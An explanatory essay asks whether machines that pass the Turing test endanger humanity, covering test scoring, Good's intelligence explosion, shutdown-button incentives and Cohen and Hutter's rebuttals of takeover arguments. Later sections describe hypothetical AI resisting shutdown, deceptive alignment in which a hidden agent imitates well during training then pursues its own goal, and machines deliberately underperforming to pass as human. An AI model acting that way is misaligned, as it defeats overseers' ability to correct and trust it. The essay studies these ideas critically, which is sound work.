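# Whether machines that pass the Turing test could endanger the human species

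## The imitation test and the meaning of a concrete danger

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a hidden partner and must say whether it is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 under the name "imitation game", and for decades afterwards programs did badly at it. Some people thought that the first machine to pass for a person would be as intelligent as one, that more intelligent machines would soon follow, and that humans would then lose control of their future or die out. Others worried that such a machine could deceive large numbers of people.

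In 2026 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a study in which language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, passed the standard form of the Turing test. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the models passed as human in conversations of five and of 15 minutes, and Jones concluded that people should be much less sure that a stranger online is human. Whether that ability, or whatever it signals about the machines that have it, puts the human species in concrete danger depends a good deal on what "passing" and "concrete" mean.

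### Turing's game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* begins with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in a separate room from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. They type their answers so that C can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make C answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help C. She probably does best by telling the truth, though insisting that she is the woman gains her little because the man can type the same words.

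Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he restated the game with a man playing B. This version led to the form most people now have in mind, the three-party test, in which a judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and must pick the human.

The questions can be about almost anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. So a machine does better in the game by pretending, including pretending to be worse at something than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia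 of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that a machine that refused to lie would lose at once, because the judge could ask it whether it was a machine.

The test also has a two-party form, without player B. Turing likened it to an oral examination, and in a 1952 radio discussion he described a jury whose members each question a single hidden player. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without really thinking about it. They can't do this in the three-party form, because one of the two players is certainly human. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, report that machines do worse in the three-party form even though the judge has to split the same five minutes between two conversations, which they attribute to the direct comparison.

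### How 70% became 30%, and then 50%

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

If judges are right at most 70% of the time, they are wrong at least 30% of the time, and contest organisers treated 30% as the pass mark. Warwick and Shah defend this reading by arguing that Turing gave numbers for his game nowhere else. They also count an "unsure" verdict as a failure to identify the machine, which makes the mark a little easier to reach. In June 2014 Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, took part in a contest at the Royal Society in London. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that it convinced 10 of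 30 judges. In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the organisers announced the result as the first pass ever.

The 30% mark is a poor standard for passing the test. A judge who is right seven times in ten can tell the machine from the human, though imperfectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Turing set the percentage and the five-minute limit only for his forecast, and anyone running the test may choose others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that in 1952 he expected a machine to need at least 100 years to pass the unrestricted game. Unless he had changed his mind since making his fifty-year forecast two years earlier, he is very unlikely to have regarded the 30% figure as a pass. Thirty judges are also too few to show what an average judge would do.

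Recent studies use 50% instead. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, justify this threshold on the grounds that at 50% the judges do no better than chance. But judges also score at chance when they guess idly or when the experiment is too small to detect a real difference, so Jones and Bergen added ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. Their judges took ELIZA for a human in only 22% of games, so they were evidently trying, and the experiment could detect a machine's failure. The judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games.

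The judges also took real humans for humans 67% of the time, so a machine in a two-party test can reach 50% and still seem less human than people do. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) therefore describes the human rate as the stricter standard. In the three-party form, the judge rejects a real human each time they pick the machine, so a machine that wins half its games does as well as its human rivals. Passing that form is a stronger result than passing the two-party form, and much stronger than Eugene Goostman's result of convincing a third of the judges.

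The length of the conversation also matters. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), judges in a three-player game could talk for as long as they liked, and GPT-4-Turbo failed. A closely related model had reached 54% in five-minute chats. A claim that a machine passed is incomplete without the number of players, the time limit and the pass mark.

### What the machines are

A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by humans. The first stage trains the program to imitate people. The program guesses the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts it slightly to improve its next guess. After a vast number of repetitions, it has picked up the statistical patterns of human language, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* puts it, and can produce natural-sounding text.

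In the second stage, developers refine the model to make it useful, often by reinforcement learning. The model tries a task, its attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If a mathematics problem is scored only on the final answer, training makes any route to the right answer more likely, whether or not a human would have taken it. Improvements in ability increasingly come from such refinement after the initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's international scientific review of AI. A current model's behaviour therefore comes only partly from imitating people, and how large that part is matters a great deal to the question of danger.

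Neither stage makes a model claim to be human. Someone usually has to write a persona prompt, a set of instructions to play a particular character. As Turing had guessed, the prompt that Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 called for deliberate errors. It described a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes, didn't take the game very seriously and didn't know too much, especially about mathematics.

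An AI agent is an AI system that acts as well as talks. It sends messages, runs programs or buys things over many steps, each depending on the results of the last. A chatbot that poses as a human can only persuade people to act, while an agent can also take some of those actions itself.

### What makes a danger concrete

People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous are often talking about harms of very different sizes. A machine that poses as a lonely widower and empties someone's savings account harms a person. Machines that flood a court or a bank with convincing messages from people who don't exist harm an institution. A civilisation suffers when people in general can no longer assume that the strangers they argue with, hire or vote alongside are real. Danger to the species means human extinction or a lasting loss of humanity's control over its future. Many frauds don't add up to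 an extinction, so anyone who argues from fraud to extinction has to explain how one would lead to the other.

The fear that thinking machines could endanger the human species dates back to the paper in which Turing proposed the test. He lists among the objections to such machines the wish that Man should be in no danger of "losing his commanding position". He thought this too insubstantial to need refuting and offered consolation instead, though he spoke more gravely about the prospect in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the fear as one of machines supplanting, enslaving or exterminating us, and leaves open whether there are good reasons for it.

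It seems reasonable to require three things before calling such a fear a concrete danger. Someone should be able to name the steps that lead from the machine to the harm, observers should have seen at least some of those steps happen, and someone should be able to estimate, at least roughly, how likely the whole sequence is.

Criminal lawyers use the word in a similar but not identical sense. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, imagine a driver who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If a car is coming the other way, the driver has endangered somebody, even if the cars miss each other. German theorists call this concrete endangerment. If the road is empty, the endangerment is only abstract, because the driver did the kind of thing that puts people in harm's way but nobody was there. German law punishes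 the two differently. Drunk driving carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the driver endangers another person's life or limb, or valuable property, by doing so.

The legal test for concrete danger looks back at a single event, and its result can depend on luck. *The Reasonableness in Recklessness* (Stark, 2019) discusses Parker, an English lodger who set fire to a sofa in a semi-detached house and later argued that he had endangered no one because the neighbours were away. A court can check afterwards whether neighbours were at home, but we can't wait to find out whether humanity was in danger, so the evidence must come from earlier steps that people can observe and survive. This is the reason for the second mark. The third mark also has a legal precedent, since Stark notes that some theorists call a danger concrete when someone is likely to be in harm's way.

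Stark's arithmetic about a sofa fire also applies to other dangers. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Parker's neighbours were at home, and a 50% chance that the fire would have killed them if they were. The chance of their dying was then 10% of 50%, or 5%. The probability falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If five steps each have an even chance of following from the last, the chance of all five happening is about 3%. Several different chains can lead to the same disaster, though, which raises the total. A story about extinction that sounds plausible at every step may still be improbable as a whole, but even a 3% chance of extinction would be appalling.

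An abstract danger can still be real. The driver on the empty road still drove dangerously, and an English court would convict him of it. Duff and Marshall dislike the label "abstract" because it covers both that driver and people who break a safety rule without putting anyone at risk. If the danger from human-seeming machines turned out not to be concrete, we would still need to ask which of those two cases it resembled.

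### A sign of danger, or a means of harm

Imitation could lead to danger by two routes, and public argument tends to run them together.

Passing the test could point to danger by showing that a machine has other abilities. Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model can pass for a human through a week of probing conversation. The conversation harms no one, but the researchers take it as evidence that the model can also plan, write software and judge people's weaknesses as well as a human can, and they fear that a machine with those abilities could escape their control. Their fear is justified only if passing the test is a reliable sign of those abilities. Warwick and Shah describe the popular version of this reasoning, in which passing means human-level intelligence and human-level intelligence means the end of humanity. They reject the claim that passing means human-level intelligence.

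On the other route, the imitation itself does the damage. For example, a language model writes to a company's accountant in her director's style, chats for a few minutes about the weekend, and asks her to pay an invoice. The model needn't match human intelligence in general or have escaped anyone's control; it may be doing just what a criminal told it to do. The harm then depends on somebody's further choice, as in Duff and Marshall's example of a person who leaves a gun in a parked car for a thief to find.

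If a simple program can fool people, passing the test is a poor sign of intelligence, which makes escape from human control less of a worry but fraud more of one. A law requiring machines to identify themselves as machines would prevent the trick on the accountant, at least where people obeyed it, but would not make a highly capable machine less capable. The two dangers can also occur together, since a machine that had escaped human control might well pose as a person to get help.

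The arguments about each route come first, then the experiments, the recorded cases and the estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are.

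## Does passing the test show that machines are about to surpass us?

Turing never argued that a machine able to pass his test would be about to take over. In 1951 he predicted that machines would become hard to tell from people and warned that they might come to outthink us, but he treated these as separate ideas. Other people later combined them to argue that a machine passing the test is a sign that machines will soon take over.

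### Turing's two talks

In his May 1951 BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing mostly argued that a computer could behave like a brain. A digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine if it has enough storage and the right program. So if a brain is also a machine, one whose behavior someone could in principle calculate, a computer could imitate it. Turing admitted that nobody knew how to write the program, and he thought it would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day. He still thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that people would struggle to tell its answers from a man's.

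Turing raised the danger later in the talk, when he turned to what he called the irrational arguments. He said that many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they don't like it, and he could see why. A machine that can think might think better than we do. Even if we kept it under control by switching off the power at the right moments, he said, we would "as a species" feel greatly humbled. Pigs or rats might supersede us too, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. The "new danger" was much closer. Turing thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

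Turing expected machines to imitate people within about fifty years, but he allowed as much as a thousand for the danger that they would surpass us. He probably wouldn't have set such different dates if he had thought the first was a sign that the second was near.

He went further in another radio talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He imagined a schoolmaster teaching a machine with one key for pleasure and another for pain. Assuming for the sake of argument that such machines were possible, he said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

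Butler's 1872 novel is a satire about a country whose people have destroyed their machines because they feared what they would evolve into. The alarmist whose book persuades them expects machines to rule people much as people rule domestic animals, and fairly kindly. People would then permanently lose control, but they would not go extinct.

Scholars dispute how seriously Turing meant all this, and some have taken it for a joke. Bernardo Gonçalves, a Brazilian researcher who has written at length on the test, thinks Turing was joking with a purpose. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Turing used irony as a method, much as David Hume had used it to get a hearing for ideas that his contemporaries found shocking. According to an earlier article, *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024), Turing meant the irony to unsettle people's confidence that they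 were superior to every other species, and he suspected that those in powerful positions would undermine intelligent machines to keep their dominance.

The *Erewhon* talk supports this reading well. Turing singled out intellectuals who feared for their jobs and told them they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. The BBC talk supports it less well, because there the threat is to everybody, and Turing said that the prospect "can give us anxiety". He may well have been both teasing and warning his listeners. But he did not mention extinction, explain why machines would want control, or treat successful imitation as the warning sign in either talk.

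### From a pass to an explosion

The argument that passing the test shows machines are about to surpass us, which Turing didn't make, depends on two premises. The first is that a machine that passes the test has human-level intelligence, meaning it can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. The second is that machines with human-level intelligence will soon improve themselves beyond human control.

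The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, made the classic case for runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

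Good's argument starts with a machine that is already far more intelligent than we are. It needs another step to cover a machine that only matches us, and Good supplied one when he answered B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for the figure. The guess has some basis, since people who can build one such machine can presumably build a bigger or faster one. The popular argument depends on this guess, but hardly anyone quotes it.

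I. J. Good was also more hopeful than his reputation suggests. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and he valued the machine at a million Keyneses. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant. He wrongly thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

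*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the later history of the idea of an intelligence explosion. The writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the explosion in 1993, and warned of the "physical extinction of the human race" if nobody could prevent or confine it. The astronomer Martin Rees put such forecasts at or beyond the visionary fringe, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues think his scepticism was reasonable at the time, because nobody yet had a formal theory or observations to support such large claims.

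In the 2000s and later, researchers developed a theory for Good's condition that the machine be docile. Steve Omohundro proposed that a machine pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, since both would help it reach that goal. Switching off the power, as Turing suggested, also turned out to be harder than it looks. As Burden and colleagues explain, Nate Soares and his co-authors considered a machine that has an off button and tries to get as much value as it can. The machine has a reason to stop people from pressing the button if its designers set a low value on being switched off, and to make people press it if they set a high one. If they balance the values exactly, it has a reason to gamble and to force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly.

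This reasoning applies to machines that maximise a value, and humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, don't obviously do that. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that capable machines would be docile by default, but it is far from proving that they would resist us.

None of this work concerns passing for human, but the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil connected the Turing test to machines surpassing us. As quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". He reasoned that brain scanning and brain modelling were improving exponentially, so engineers would soon have the hardware and software to copy human intelligence. He told IEEE Spectrum that by 2029 computers would match and then quickly exceed human abilities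 in the areas where humans were still ahead. He put the singularity itself in 2045, 16 years later. He also looks forward to it, which people leave out when they use his timetable to support the view that passing the test means doom.

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, the computer scientist Kevin Korb wrote that passing a "genuine" Turing test would be enough to launch the singularity. He held this view even though he accepted the objection of the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that anything like human intelligence must be able to engage with the physical world, which the test doesn't examine. Korb didn't expect this soon. He called every forecast of human-level AI before 2029 silly and thought 500 years a far more reasonable estimate for the software needed to model a brain.

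Korb never says what makes a test genuine, and his whole claim depends on that word. He knew that weak programs had fooled people before. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary thought she was exchanging messages with him when she was typing to his program ELIZA, and a program called PARRY passed as a paranoid schizophrenic. If a genuine test is one that only a machine with human-level intelligence could pass, then passing it shows human-level intelligence, but only by definition, and we still have to find out whether any actual test is genuine. If a genuine test is the game as Turing described it, language models have now passed a version of it, centuries earlier than Korb estimated and without modelling a brain.

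### The schoolboy and the silent machine

Warwick and Shah wrote *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* to rebut this reasoning. They had a stake because they ran the 2014 contest in which the program Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, had objected that "of course" nobody had passed the test, since we were still a very long way from human-level AI.

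Shanahan assumes that only a machine with human-level intelligence can pass. Eugene obviously lacked it, so on that assumption Eugene hadn't passed. Warwick and Shah reply that if he is right, and Kurzweil is right about what follows from human-level intelligence, the 2014 result should have led to human extinction. It didn't, so at least one of them is wrong, and Warwick and Shah say it is Shanahan. In their view, passing shows only that a machine can hold its own version of a human conversation for a short time.

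The transcripts are better evidence than the joke about still being here, which proves little because Kurzweil allowed years for the explosion. One judge, an expert on machines and robotics, asked Eugene how heavy he was. The program replied that its grandfather had taught it not to disclose information about itself, then tried to change the subject by asking where the judge was from. Asked about its qualifications, it refused to tell. The judge decided that Eugene was human. A 13-year-old writing in a foreign language might well dodge such questions, so the character excused the program's failures.

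The human players also helped the programs seem human. In a test of another program, JFred, a judge asked the human player for a name and got the answer "i dont kno". The judge took the human for a machine and JFred for an American man, even though JFred had just remarked, unprompted, that atheism was only a belief system.

Warwick and Shah report that at the 2014 event, a judge typed "good day" to the program Cleverbot and got no reply, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge tried again several times, then gave a verdict of "unsure", which counts for the machine under Warwick and Shah's rules. If three judges in ten did the same, a silent machine would pass, even if it were unplugged. Passing under these rules therefore doesn't by itself show that a machine has human-level intelligence.

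This is a good argument against the scoring rule, but a much weaker one against the test. The silent machine scores points because judges may answer "unsure" and because 30% is enough to pass. In the current three-party test, the judge has to pick one of the two players as the human, and would nearly always pick the one who answers. A forced choice would also have made the robotics expert compare Eugene with the other player. The expert knew that one of the two was a machine but marked both as human. Warwick and Shah show that passing their own contest is no sign of human-level intelligence, but they claim this about every version of the test, and they would need evidence from the harder versions to support that.

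Their title also suggests more than they argue for. They say they don't wish to dispute that human-level AI would end humanity, only that passing the test means such AI has arrived, so the 2015 paper offers no assurance that humans are safe. Warwick himself had forecast in his 1997 book *March of the Machines* that machines would become more intelligent than humans and take over from them.

### How much a pass can prove

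Shanahan treats human-level intelligence as a requirement for passing the test, while Warwick and Shah say that passing has no relationship with such intelligence beyond short conversation. Most evidence lies somewhere between proof and irrelevance. The standard measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Good, who helped develop this method, insists in his 1965 paper that a rational person should weigh the evidence together with how probable the hypothesis was beforehand.

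Passing the test is strong evidence that a machine has human-level intelligence only if less capable machines usually fail it.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 machines have human-level intelligence, and that 90 of those 100 pass the test. These figures and the ones in the table are made up to illustrate the method. How strongly a pass indicates human-level intelligence then depends only on how many of the other 900 machines also pass.

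| Share of less capable machines that pass | Less capable machines that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a machine that passed is human-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 18 | 67% |
| 30% | 270 | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 540 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 810 | 1 | 10% |

Before the test, any one of these machines had a 10% chance of being human-level. A pass raises that to 67% if the test stops nearly all the weaker machines, but leaves it at 10% if they pass as often as human-level ones. Someone who starts by giving human-level machines no chance will learn nothing from the test, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data.

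Nobody knows the true percentages, but past results suggest that a high share of machines below human level pass short tests. With Jones and Bergen's judges, ELIZA scored only eight points below the mark that Eugene had to reach. GPT-4 passed in five-minute chats, though it plainly could not do most intellectual work as well as people.

However, a machine that sustains a long conversation is doing more than looking up answers. One way to pass without intelligence would be to store a reply to everything a judge might say, but this can't work for long. If a judge had 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a machine would need replies for a million conversations after two turns and for a thousand billion billion billion after ten. Gonçalves cites the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's calculation that a machine relying on memory alone could converse for less than a minute, even if it used the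 information capacity of the entire known universe. But a weak program can use other methods, such as changing the subject, as Eugene did.

Gonçalves would reply that Eugene and ELIZA should never have been in the sample. He argues that Turing meant the test for machines that learn and excluded any machine built specially to pass. In the *Erewhon* talk, Turing did say that arranging a machine's education to produce a structure fixed in advance would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". Leaving out programs that rely on prepared tricks would remove many of the weak machines that do well, so a pass would be stronger evidence of a machine's ability.

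Still, Turing probably didn't draw the line so firmly. His 1950 paper described a machine programmed to make deliberate mistakes in the game, which sounds a lot like coaching. The restriction also wouldn't exclude GPT-4, which learned English from examples and then played a character that researchers had written for it.

Gonçalves also warns against the AI effect, the habit of deciding that a task never needed intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. He asks who, before language models existed, would have said that learning and using a language took no intelligence. That's a fair point against anyone who thinks passing the test means nothing. But the argument about takeover requires machines that can do most of what people do, and a machine can have a good deal of intelligence without being able to do that.

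In the same *Erewhon* talk, Turing came close to making the statistical point. He said that if engineers made a machine elaborate enough, it could do very well in any range of tests, but that this would hardly be adequate proof that it simulated a mind. Sooner or later, he said, the difference would show because the machine would keep making one kind of error that nobody could correct by argument. A machine that could learn from experience would impress him much more.

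One reason to think longer tests are better evidence is that it takes time to notice that someone keeps making the same mistake. Each extra minute gives the judge another chance to expose a weak machine, so fewer weak machines pass and the likelihood ratio gradually rises. Warwick and Shah mock the idea that length matters, saying that if a five-minute pass is harmless and a ten-minute pass means human-level intelligence, there must be some moment in between at which we are all doomed. But the evidence can build up gradually. Shanahan said, more plausibly, that Turing would have wanted much longer conversations before speaking of human-level AI. Language models passed as human for 15 minutes in the 2026 study, which is better evidence than passing for five, but a 15-minute chat still leaves out most of what people use their minds for.

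Failing the test is even weaker evidence than passing it. A machine could be far more capable than any human and fail because it answered too quickly, knew too much or wouldn't lie about what it was. Turing asked whether machines might do something that ought to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. The test could therefore fail to warn us as well as give false alarms, since the machine that Good described might never pass it.

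### Measuring ability directly

Turing had good reason to propose a conversation as the test in 1950, because there was no machine whose abilities anyone could examine in detail. Researchers in 2026 can instead give a machine actual work and see how much of it gets done.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour for the best models, and it has grown quickly since.

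Mathematics is another direct measure, because a proof is right or wrong no matter who wrote it. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a computer program can check it. By 2026, AI models had solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve.

These results don't establish human-level intelligence either. Completing a task half the time is a low standard for an employee, and software and mathematics suit machines unusually well because a program can check so many of the answers. But the results bear on Good's argument more directly than small talk does. His explosion begins when machines can design machines well, and much of designing an AI system is writing software, running experiments and doing mathematics. Good did expect an ultraintelligent machine to need fluency in ordinary language, mainly so that its instructor could teach it quickly, but being fluent doesn't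 make a person or a machine able to design computers.

The argument for runaway improvement therefore doesn't depend on the Turing test, and showing that a good conversation isn't proof of human-level intelligence doesn't refute it. It depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If better machines find further improvements faster than those improvements get harder to find, progress speeds up, roughly as Good imagined. Progress levels off if the remaining problems get harder faster than the machines get better, or if everyone has to wait for new chips and slow experiments. METR measured how fast abilities have been growing with people still doing part of the research, so we can't infer from its measurements what would happen once machines did all of it.

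## Would a machine that imitates humans well be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), the computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter conclude that even a very advanced imitation learner, a system that developers train only to do what a human would do in the same situation, would probably not wipe us out. Most people who worry about human-seeming machines assume that a better imitation is more dangerous, but Cohen and Hutter think it is, if anything, less likely to cause extinction.

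Their main argument is that a machine that gained total control over humanity and then let everyone die would be an "extremely poor imitation of any human", and easy to tell from a real one. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people who somehow did would then let everyone die. Training pushes an imitation learner towards behaviour indistinguishable from a human's, so the better the training works, the less likely such a catastrophe becomes.

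Cohen and Hutter's argument would make passing a Turing test close to proof of safety, but only if the test were far harsher than any that researchers have run. Judges in those experiments see a few minutes of chat. The argument requires a machine that matches people in everything it does, including how it handles a company's bank account when nobody is judging it. A chatbot could pass for human in conversation and still act very differently from a person when given control of the account.

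The claim is also only about extinction. A good imitator of humans could imitate a swindler, and nothing in the argument rules that out.

### Four ways a predictor might go wrong

To imitate a person, a machine has to predict what the person would do. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct six arguments that a very good predictor could turn against us, drawing on blog posts, a short story, a tweet and a technical paper, and reply to each. In most of these arguments, part of the machine takes over the whole machine and uses it to pursue its own goals. Researchers say such a part has goals and beliefs, meaning that its calculations favour certain results and rely on a certain picture of the world.

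The *attention director* argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years about extinction from AI. Predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about. For example, a machine predicting a chess player's next move should spend its effort on the few moves worth considering. Some part of the machine must make those decisions, with accurate prediction as its goal. Most goals are easier to reach with the whole world's resources, so this part would try to take control of humanity to predict better.

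Cohen and Hutter reject the last step. The attention director's actions have only ever changed the calculation it belongs to, and its job ends when the prediction comes out. A model of the world in which its choices affect only that calculation fits all its experience, and is much simpler than one in which they also affect things on Earth. Even if the machine must understand the Earth to predict people, and the Earth contains the computer it runs on, a perfect description of the Earth would include only what the attention director actually does. To choose between options, it would also need to work out what would happen if it did things that it won't in fact do. Linking those imagined choices to the description takes extra machinery, which predicting people gives it no reason to develop.

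That seems right for a part that only steers a calculation. It's less obviously right for a language model, because the text it learns from includes a lot about how language models work and how people use their outputs.

The strangest of the six is the *Cartesian demon* argument. It comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks only that it might be correct. A good predictor weighs many explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings in some other world are broadcasting the data, in case a predictor somewhere is simulating them. They copy human behaviour faithfully for a long time, then insert a few well-timed "mistakes" that lead to the construction of an AI that serves them. A predictor that gave this explanation enough weight would reproduce the mistakes.

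But the beings would need a way to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. Whatever method they used, the predictor could explain its data without them, as coming from a world picked by that method. Cohen and Hutter say that this explanation is simpler, so a predictor should prefer it. If adding the beings made the explanation simpler, we would also have to suspect that a demon was producing our own experiences.

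David Krueger's *simplicity of optimality* argument is that "achieve this in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this the way a human would". An imitator might therefore learn the simpler description from human actions that fit it, and start acting optimally in similar situations. On this view, the optimal way to do almost anything begins with taking control of everyone who might interfere.

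Cohen and Hutter think a machine able to take over the world could surely tell human planning from the planning a takeover would require. People may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't take over the world to make sure they can finish it. The machine also has to account for all its data at once, and it would be clumsy to theorise that people act like people except in a few particular situations, where they act like perfect planners.

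The *character destiny* argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, who thinks it only plausible enough to discuss. A machine that imitates human writing comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the story in the usual way, with the AI taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter don't expect a machine to make this mistake by default, but they accept that a user could deliberately cause it. Even then, they say, the machine would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. Typing that an AI seized the power grid doesn't give anyone control of it, even on a computer connected to the internet.

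The answer to Krueger is that people don't do what Krueger's machine would do. The answer to Branwen relies instead on the limits of human knowledge, because Branwen's machine would need to know something that people don't. That answer would be much weaker if the machine knew more than any human author.

### A planner inside the imitator

In a 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky made the *rational subroutine* argument that if a machine can simulate a human working out how to reach a goal, then the ability to work out how to reach goals exists somewhere inside it. This would be alarming if, as Cohen and Hutter add, the part with that ability will discover that controlling humans is the best way to reach its goals and will therefore control them.

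It is hard to deny Yudkowsky's premise that a machine that can reproduce an engineer's plan for a bridge must be able to plan a bridge, or do something equivalent. Cohen and Hutter first object that "planning" has two meanings here. Human planning is fairly good, and it stops when the result is good enough. The kind of planning that leads to world conquest uses every available resource to make success slightly more certain. An imitator needs only the human kind, because that's the kind in its data.

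They also point out a more basic mistake. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what each action would do, and it outputs a plan. Suppose the imitator is predicting a businesswoman who wants to manufacture computers, and her available actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. The routine works out which keystrokes would get the computers built, but it doesn't send any emails or move any money. It only puts values into a computer's memory, which the rest of the imitator uses to predict what the businesswoman will type next.

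A plan computed inside the imitator would carry itself out only if the planner were choosing which values to write into memory, and its goal were something that writing them would bring about in the real world. The imitator's planner solves a different problem, because it is there to predict people, and people don't plan by choosing what to write into the memory of the computer that is predicting them.

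This is a good answer to the idea that a planner inside a machine must break out, but it's less reassuring about what people might do with the planner. If someone turns the imitator into an AI agent whose emails are really sent, a plan will take effect, though it would still be the sort of plan a human would make. Later training could also put the ability to plan to other uses, which matters a good deal for the models that companies sell.

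### An agent that waits

Safety researchers take the *deceptive alignment* argument most seriously, and following it requires knowing how neural networks are trained. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. After each prediction, the training procedure changes these values slightly to bring the network's predictions closer to what a person did. When training ends, the developers put the network to use.

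Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training a neural network might produce a hidden agent with a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitators. Consider two networks that predict people equally well. One works out what a human would do and outputs that. The other contains a hidden agent that reasons from three true facts: it is part of a program running on a machine on Earth, its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and its outputs after training will affect the world. The agent therefore has a reason to imitate humans perfectly until training ends, so that training doesn't alter it, and to pursue its own goal afterwards. The two networks behave identically in training, so the developers can't tell them apart by their results. Hubinger and colleagues argue only that the second kind might emerge, not that it is more likely.

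Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in the 2019 paper concern agents trained by reinforcement learning, not imitators. People have since applied the paper to every kind of machine learning, and Cohen and Hutter reasonably complain that you learn little about one algorithm by studying another.

They then argue against the three beliefs. A part of an imitator need not assume that the world will continue after its current prediction. We expect any intelligent thing to assume this because our own world carries on from one day to the next. But training keeps the part only if it helps with the current prediction, and it can do that perfectly well while treating the world as ending when the prediction comes out. It also doesn't need any view about which object in the world "it" is, and existing planning programs work without one.

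Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that the hidden agent couldn't protect itself. Since the predictions are good, some other part of the network must be doing the imitating. The hidden agent only approves the result every time during training, and Cohen and Hutter write that "a rock could do that." Training should therefore replace the agent with something that always says yes, or reuse its parameters for something helpful, such as spotting exceptions. The agent can't steer this process either, because its only choice is whether to approve the imitation, and one yes-or-no choice can't control adjustments to an enormous number of parameters. Disapproving would also make the predictions worse and lead to a larger correction.

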